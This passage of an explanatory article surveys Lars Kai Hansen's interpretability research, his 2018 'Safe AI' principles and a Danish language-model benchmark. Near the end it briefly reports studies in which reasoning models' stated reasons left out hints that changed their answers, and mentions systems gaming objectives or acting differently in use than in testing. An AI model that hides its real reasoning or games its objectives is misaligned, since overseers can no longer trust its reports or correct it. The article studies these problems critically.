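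Dorszewski and colleagues found that convexity and agreement with people rose together in the first half of the layers of the image networks they studied, but were strongly negatively correlated in the late layers of fine-tuned networks. They also changed each property in turn to see how the other responded. Reshaping the last layer of six pretrained networks to match human judgements raised agreement by an average of 13.7 percentage points and convexity by 3.1, though convexity rose in only five of the six. Fine-tuning the same networks raised convexity by 26.9 points, but its effect on agreement ranged from a fall of 7.4 points to a rise of 10.0.

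### The paths of reasoning models

Hansen's group has also studied how a model moves through latent space as it works on a problem. A language model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token's internal representation is a point in latent space, and together these points form a path. Reasoning models, which learn to write out long chains of thought, produce more text on harder problems. In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) asked whether the shape of the path also changes on harder problems.

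They measured the path's directness, the straight-line distance from start to end divided by the distance travelled. Someone who walks three kilometres east and four north travels seven kilometres but ends up five from the start, so the directness is 5/7, about 0.71. Longer paths tend to be less direct simply because they have more steps. In a random walk, the distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps, so a walk four times as long is about half as direct. Harder problems may therefore seem to produce more wandering paths merely because their answers are longer.

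To remove this effect, Gjølbye and colleagues fitted the relation between directness and the logarithm of answer length, then correlated what was left with difficulty. They did this for six pairs of models, each consisting of a reasoning model and a similar model without reasoning training. The test had 500 problems each from competitive programming, mathematics and Boolean satisfiability, which asks whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. They estimated difficulty from the answers of 32 models, using a formula in which the chance of success depends on a model's ability θ minus the problem's difficulty b:

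P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

In programming, the correction changed the reasoning models' median correlation between difficulty and directness from −0.73 to +0.41. Harder problems thus produced straighter paths than their length would predict. The corrected figure for the comparison models was −0.04. The two groups of models differed less in mathematics (+0.05 against −0.11) and hardly at all in satisfiability (+0.26 against +0.24). The paper's title therefore fits the programming results but not the results in all three domains.

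The cause is still unknown. In most of the reasoning models, the programming effect coincided with more changes of strategy and more expressions of uncertainty in the text. But the path and the text come from the same answers, so neither explains the other. When the researchers pushed the representations along the direction that encodes difficulty, the shape of the path did not change in proportion. The comparison models don't mark where their reasoning ends, so the researchers had to infer it. All the paired models were open and had at most about 32 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the leading models of late 2026.

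### Concepts inside EEG models

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of EEG Foundation Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lehn-Schiøler, Kjær and colleagues (2026) returned to the project's main test case. They studied three networks, SleepFM, REVE and LaBraM, which had learned general patterns from 2,500 to 585,000 hours of recordings. They fine-tuned each network to tell normal from abnormal EEG, using recordings from 3,036 people. These were made with a device from the start-up BrainCapture, where several of the authors work.

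A network can represent more features than its latent space has dimensions by letting the features overlap, so a single dimension rarely has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is designed to separate them. It converts each representation into a much longer list of features, sets all but the largest few to zero and reconstructs the original from those that remain. In one SleepFM layer, for example, it turned 128 numbers into 1,024 features, of which only 64 could be active at once.

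Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues checked that this translation kept the information the classifier needs. They used AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen abnormal recording a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. The networks had AUROCs between 0.939 and 0.954, and replacing a layer with its reconstruction lowered the AUROC by at most 0.017.

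They then tried to remove one concept at a time, such as abnormality, age, sex or medication. To remove abnormality, they took the features most closely aligned with it and set them to their average values in normal recordings. They used simple classifiers to measure how much information about abnormality was left and whether information about age had survived. As a control, they repeated the procedure with randomly chosen features.

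In SleepFM's later layers, the researchers could selectively remove information about abnormality or age. REVE also encoded abnormality, but removing it damaged the information about age as well. The researchers called the worst such cases, including the removal of age from LaBraM's fourth layer, "wrecking-ball" interventions because they were no more selective than changing features at random. If a network's representations of age and disease overlap this much, it may use a patient's age as evidence of disease. None of the networks encoded sex strongly enough for a useful test.

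Another small network translated the representations into a frequency spectrum, so that the results were in terms EEG specialists use. In a SleepFM example, changing 164 features of the model's representation of an abnormal recording reduced the excess slow waves and restored the weakened alpha rhythm, bringing the whole spectrum into the normal range. The paper presents this as "physical proof" of control over a concept, but the intervention changes only the model's representation, so the spectrum shows what the model associates with a normal EEG.

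The translation recovers the strength of each frequency but not the timing, so it cannot reproduce the shape of a wave. This is a serious limitation for epilepsy, because doctors recognise epileptic discharges partly by their sharp shape, and 76% of the abnormal recordings contained such discharges. The method can also test only concepts that the researchers have chosen in advance and have labels for.

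Spectra and clinical concepts are closer to the terms doctors use than a list of 1,024 features, but Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues did not test whether they help doctors. An explanation can describe a model correctly without helping its user spot the model's mistakes. Testing whether the explanations help would require comparing doctors' decisions on the same recordings with and without them. The PatternLocal tests did not measure usefulness either, since they compared attribution maps with known shapes and lesions and involved no users.

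## The "Safe AI" principles and his part in the Danish debate

Hansen publicly called for explainability in 2018, years before his recent studies of it. It was one of eight principles he called "Safe AI". He used the term to mean responsible AI in general, so the list also covers privacy, fairness and openness.

Hansen used the name "Safe AI" in a June 2018 article for the Danish weekly Mandag Morgen, titled *Kunstig intelligens – dommedag eller Safe AI nu?* ("Artificial intelligence: doomsday or Safe AI now?"). On 23 November he presented the principles to the Danish parliament's education and research committee. The fullest version is his note *Hvad er Safe AI?* ("What is Safe AI?"), dated 10 January 2019, which explains each principle and cites research for it.

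Doomsday was topical at the time. In a March 2018 DTU interview, *Should we fear AI?*, Hansen's colleague Ole Winther saw "an element of hysteria" in the debate and thought human-level AI might be a thousand years away. Winther's immediate worry was AI in weapons, which he wanted international conventions to ban. In his note, Hansen takes no position on how soon such an AI might arrive.

### The eight principles

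| Safe AI... | Hansen's explanation | Methods he pointed to |
|---|---|---|
| is secure | Tested, verified and robust against well-informed attacks | Software verification, training on inputs altered to fool the model |
| is self-aware | Understands its role and uncertainty, and can refuse to act | Declining to answer when confidence is low |
| can keep a secret | Has privacy built in | Differential privacy |
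| has well-defined values | Free of stereotypes, and understands emotions | Fairness constraints, corrected word representations, word lists for emotion |
| has social skills | Understands relationships and what its users know | Social media data, knowledge graphs |
| understands power | Understands the context and consequences of data and actions | Knowledge graphs, causal models, a poker program |
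| is documented | Transparent, and can explain its decisions | Explanations of models and single decisions, audits |
| is open source | Methods, code and test results are available | Public code, such as Google's TensorFlow |

The principle about power changed between the two later texts. In the slides, Hansen linked it to "digital self-defence", which suggests protection for citizens. In the note, it instead requires the system to understand the consequences of its own actions.

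Under the security principle, Hansen distinguished verification, which ensures that a system behaves as planned, from testing, which measures its effects and limits statistically. He also wanted AI to be certified against attackers who know how it works. Such an attacker can change every pixel in a picture slightly, each in the direction that increases the model's error. In a linear model with 10,000 inputs and weights of size 0.1, shifting each input by 0.01 can move the output by 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10.

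Hansen cited a 2016 paper by Alexey Kurakin, Ian Goodfellow and Samy Bengio, who trained image classifiers on pictures altered in this way. The training helped against attacks computed in a single step. A certificate would have to cover every attack up to a stated strength, so the method does not meet Hansen's standard.

### When a system should decline to answer

When explaining self-awareness, Hansen called consciousness a well-defined psychological concept. He described it as the function that gathers information from the senses and the body so that all parts of a system work on the same task. Many philosophers and neuroscientists would dispute that the concept is well defined. But his practical demand doesn't depend on that, because it only requires a system to recognise when its answer is doubtful and then "veto" the action.

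For this he cited *The Error-Reject Tradeoff* (1997), which he wrote with Liisberg and Salamon. The basic rule is older and compares two costs. Suppose that an error costs E, that declining costs D, and that the system's best answer is right with probability p. Answering then costs (1 − p) · E on average, so the system should decline when:

(1 − p) · E > D, which means p < 1 − D/E

If an error costs 1 and declining costs 0.1, the system should decline whenever its confidence is below 90%. For example, suppose it is 99% confident in 700 cases, 85% confident in 200 and 60% confident in 100, and that these figures are accurate:

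| Policy | Expected errors | Cases declined | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 77 | 0 | 77 |
| Decline below 70% | 37 | 100 | 47 |
| Decline below 90% | 7 | 300 | 37 |
| Decline everything | 0 | 1,000 | 100 |

The rule halves the total cost, but the system would have answered 230 of the 300 declined cases correctly. Hansen, Liisberg and Salamon studied problems in which almost every doubtful case is a choice between the right answer and one alternative, and showed that at most half of the first cases a system declines would have been errors. They also analysed using the level of agreement among the members of an ensemble to judge confidence, a method that follows from Hansen's earlier work.

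The rule fails if the confidence figures are wrong. If the system is right in only 80% of the 700 cases where it reports 99% confidence, it makes 140 errors and the total cost rises to 170, more than if it had declined everything. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* distinguishes ambiguity, where a case could belong to more than one class, from novelty, where a case is unlike the training data. A model can be very confident about a novel case, so a threshold on confidence alone may miss it.

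The 90% rule can also fail when a system carries out a task in many steps. If each of 20 steps has a 99% chance of being right, and errors are independent, the whole task succeeds only 82% of the time. A system that applied the rule to each step would not decline at any step, even though the task as a whole falls below the threshold.

### Privacy, values and power

Differential privacy gives the principle about secrets an exact meaning. It limits how much one person's data can change what a system reveals. Let A and B be two datasets that differ only in one person's record. A method M satisfies the definition with privacy level ε if, for every set S of possible outputs:

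P(M(A) is in S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(B) is in S)

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. Adding random noise with an average size of 1/ε is one way to protect a count, such as the number of patients with a disease. With ε = 0.5, the published number is off by 2 on average, and no result becomes more than 1.65 times as likely because of one person's record. An error of 2 hardly matters in a count of 10,000 but can make a count of 3 useless. Registry data of the kind used for life2vec contain many such small groups.

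Engineers can also measure fairness, but only after someone has chosen a definition. Suppose that 50 of 100 people in one group will default on a loan, compared with 20 of 100 in another. A model flags 80% of those who will default and 20% of those who won't, in both groups. The model is fair if fairness means equal error rates. It is unfair if fairness means that a flag is equally reliable in both groups, because 80% of the people flagged in the first group will default (40 of 50), compared with half in the second (16 of 32). Hansen wrote that developers can make a system's decisions follow a specific set of values, but he did not say who should choose between such definitions.

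His evidence for social skills and an understanding of power is much weaker. For relationships, he cited a study of the demographics of Twitter users, and for the consequences of actions, he cited DeepStack, a program that beat professional poker players. Poker has fixed rules and a known payoff for every outcome, unlike the situations an AI system faces in a hospital or a public office. Hansen gave no test for either principle, so both are better read as aims. Social skills also conflict with privacy, because a system needs personal information to understand a user's relationships and knowledge.

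### Whether AI can explain its decisions

Hansen wrote that, contrary to the general view, it is technically possible "in many cases" to explain decisions made by AI. His examples were a network that classifies sleep stages from EEG, which he had helped study, and LIME, a technique that explains one prediction at a time. He concluded that AI could meet the expectations of Europe's data protection rules, and that society could audit AI systems as it audits companies' financial and environmental accounts.

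Researchers at his university now describe the situation more cautiously. DTU's *Artificial intelligence* states that "we cannot always explain" how AI arrives at a specific solution. In a sponsored Computerworld article, *AI udvikler sig hurtigere, end vi kan nå at forstå den* (2026) ("AI is developing faster than we can understand it"), DTU professor Søren Hauberg called the way developers train models "rather hope-based", because they don't know whether a model has learned the patterns they intended. He wanted much more systematic testing before AI takes over central tasks.

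Language models can also write out reasons for their answers, but these may be incomplete. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic added hints to test questions and examined cases where the hint changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasons mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Hansen's group found in 2025 that common attribution methods, including LIME, can highlight irrelevant inputs.

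This evidence does not contradict his claim, because he said only "in many cases". But a method that explains every decision may still give wrong explanations, and the note does not require anyone to check them. This problem affects the proposal for audits less, because an auditor can measure a system's error rates without understanding its internal workings.

### Openness and the missing principle

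Hansen argued that open source reduces errors, builds trust and is compatible with business. His example was TensorFlow, a toolbox for building neural networks. Publishing a capable trained model is riskier, because anyone with its weights can retrain it to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. People may also be able to extract training data from the weights, which would break the principle about secrets. Hansen asked for open methods, code and test results but did not mention weights, so a developer could follow much of the openness principle without releasing the model. Methods and code can still help someone build a harmful system.

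The list does not address systems that pursue goals against their users' wishes, a problem that was already known. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, had discussed systems that earn a high score in ways their designers did not intend, and the difficulty of supervising systems whose work people cannot fully check. Hansen's demand for verification covers part of this problem, but a system can behave as planned in every test and differently in use. His list also lets the AI veto an unsafe action but does not require that people be able to stop or correct the AI.

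The argument for the list is that it gives developers and authorities something definite to work with. An authority can require a test report, a value of ε or a record of how often a system declines. Hansen described the list as a vision based on "concrete and realistic" technology, and he called testing, validation and verification well-defined engineering concepts. The public debate was rarely this precise. According to NordMedia Network's *Unclear Description of AI in Danish Media*, a study by Sne Scott Hansen of the University of Copenhagen found that Danish newspapers were often ambiguous about what they meant by AI and how people would use it.

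### Proposals to parliament and their reception

In the slides for parliament, Hansen put the principles under the heading "responsible AI, under democratic control". He called for basic research and a national programme to teach Safe AI. The programme would build on DTU's introductory machine learning course, which had already expanded through automation and streaming. It would bring companies, public authorities, the media and people at home up to the level of Widex, a Danish hearing-aid maker that had taken three years to turn basic research from 2015 into a product.

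Hansen also proposed a Danish AI with common sense and "calibrated values". It would be built on a Danish knowledge graph, with links such as "Copenhagen – capital of – Denmark", drawn from open sources such as Wikipedia and Wikidata. He pointed out that the politicians already used Google's knowledge graph whenever they searched.

The clearest sign of uptake is a promotional page from the government's investment agency. Invest in Denmark's *Denmark paves the way for the implementation of trust by design* reprints all eight principles and presents them as methods that companies can readily apply, which is true of differential privacy but hardly of an understanding of power. The page also quotes Hansen's commercial argument that without trust users won't share data, and that without data there is no AI and no business. It describes three government initiatives on data ethics (a toolbox for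 companies, reporting in annual accounts and a label for companies that comply) but does not claim that they came from Hansen's list.

Later efforts to build a Danish AI have focused on language models, which learn from large amounts of text. In *Danish Foundation Models*, Enevoldsen, Lasse Hansen and colleagues (2023) warned that small languages could fall behind because training is expensive and large companies have little incentive to serve them. Lars Kai Hansen is not among the authors. Another project, described in Computer Weekly's *Government backs Danish version of ChatGPT*, is led by the Danish Chamber of Commerce, with IBM Denmark among its partners. Researchers at the University of Southern Denmark have built a small model, Mimir. According to the university, it performs better in Danish than models up to nine times its size but does not compete with the largest versions of ChatGPT.

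### Measuring how well language models know Danish

Hansen later contributed a way to test such models. He and Martin Carsten Nielsen of the start-up Alvenir supervised Holm's master's thesis, *Are GLLMs Danoliterate?* (2024). The three then developed the work in *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (Holm, Hansen and Nielsen, 2024). "Danoliteracy" means a model's command of Danish and its knowledge of Danish society.

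The benchmark has eight tests. The largest consists of 605 multiple-choice questions from the official test for people applying for Danish citizenship. Others cover common sense, reading comprehension, news summaries, and recognising names and emotions in text. On each test, the best model gets 100 and the worst 0, with the rest in proportion, and a model's overall index is its average across all eight:

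points on one test = 100 × (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

One test uses 78 questions that people had asked on Twitter, each with two to nine human replies. It measures how often the model's reply is the least similar to the others. This happened 29% of the time for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 35% for the stronger GPT-4, each with a margin of 5 percentage points. Replies score better when they resemble what people wrote on Twitter, so a better answer can score worse.

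Holm and colleagues ranked 83 models. OpenAI's GPT-4 models and o1, along with Anthropic's Claude Opus, ranked highest, while the best open-weight model, Llama 3 70B, only matched GPT-3.5. This was awkward for Hansen's principle of openness, since the models that were best at Danish were closed. These models are now old, so the ranking does not show whether the gap remains in late 2026.

To check the ranking, the researchers asked Danish speakers to compare answers from pairs of anonymous models. The 477 responses covered 18 models and gave a ranking that correlated at about 0.8 with the index. The index correlated at only about 0.5 with two English benchmarks. This is weak evidence that a separate Danish test is necessary, because the comparisons covered only 12 and 15 shared models and the margins of error are wide.

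Models that did well on one test usually did well on the others, and a single underlying dimension accounted for 75% of the variation in scores. The paper's headline figure of 95% comes from factor analysis, which concentrates on the variation the tests share. The models ranged from very small ones to the largest commercial systems, so much of this pattern may reflect that larger models are better at most tasks. The pattern may not hold among a few leading models of similar strength.

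Holm and colleagues acknowledged that the best models already scored close to 100% on the citizenship test and that public test questions can end up in training data. They also warned that a high score does not prove a model is fair, safe or robust. The benchmark thus meets part of Hansen's demand for testing, but the project's measures of toxicity and of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy were still preliminary.

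### His public statements since 2019

Several of Hansen's colleagues entered the public debate after ChatGPT appeared. Adler-Nissen, Søgaard and colleagues wrote in the newspaper Politiken that the challenges of language models were shaking the foundations of society (*Can you date more than one chatbot at a time?*, 2023). The article's four authors included Sune Lehmann, who led the life2vec study, but not Hansen. The Pioneer Centre for AI's list of press coverage up to August 2025, *P1 in the Media*, does not name Hansen, though most of its entries name no researcher.

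Hansen's latest known dated statement on AI policy is the January 2019 note. No statement by him from 2023 to 2026 on chatbots, regulation or extreme risk has been found, so his current views on these subjects are unknown.
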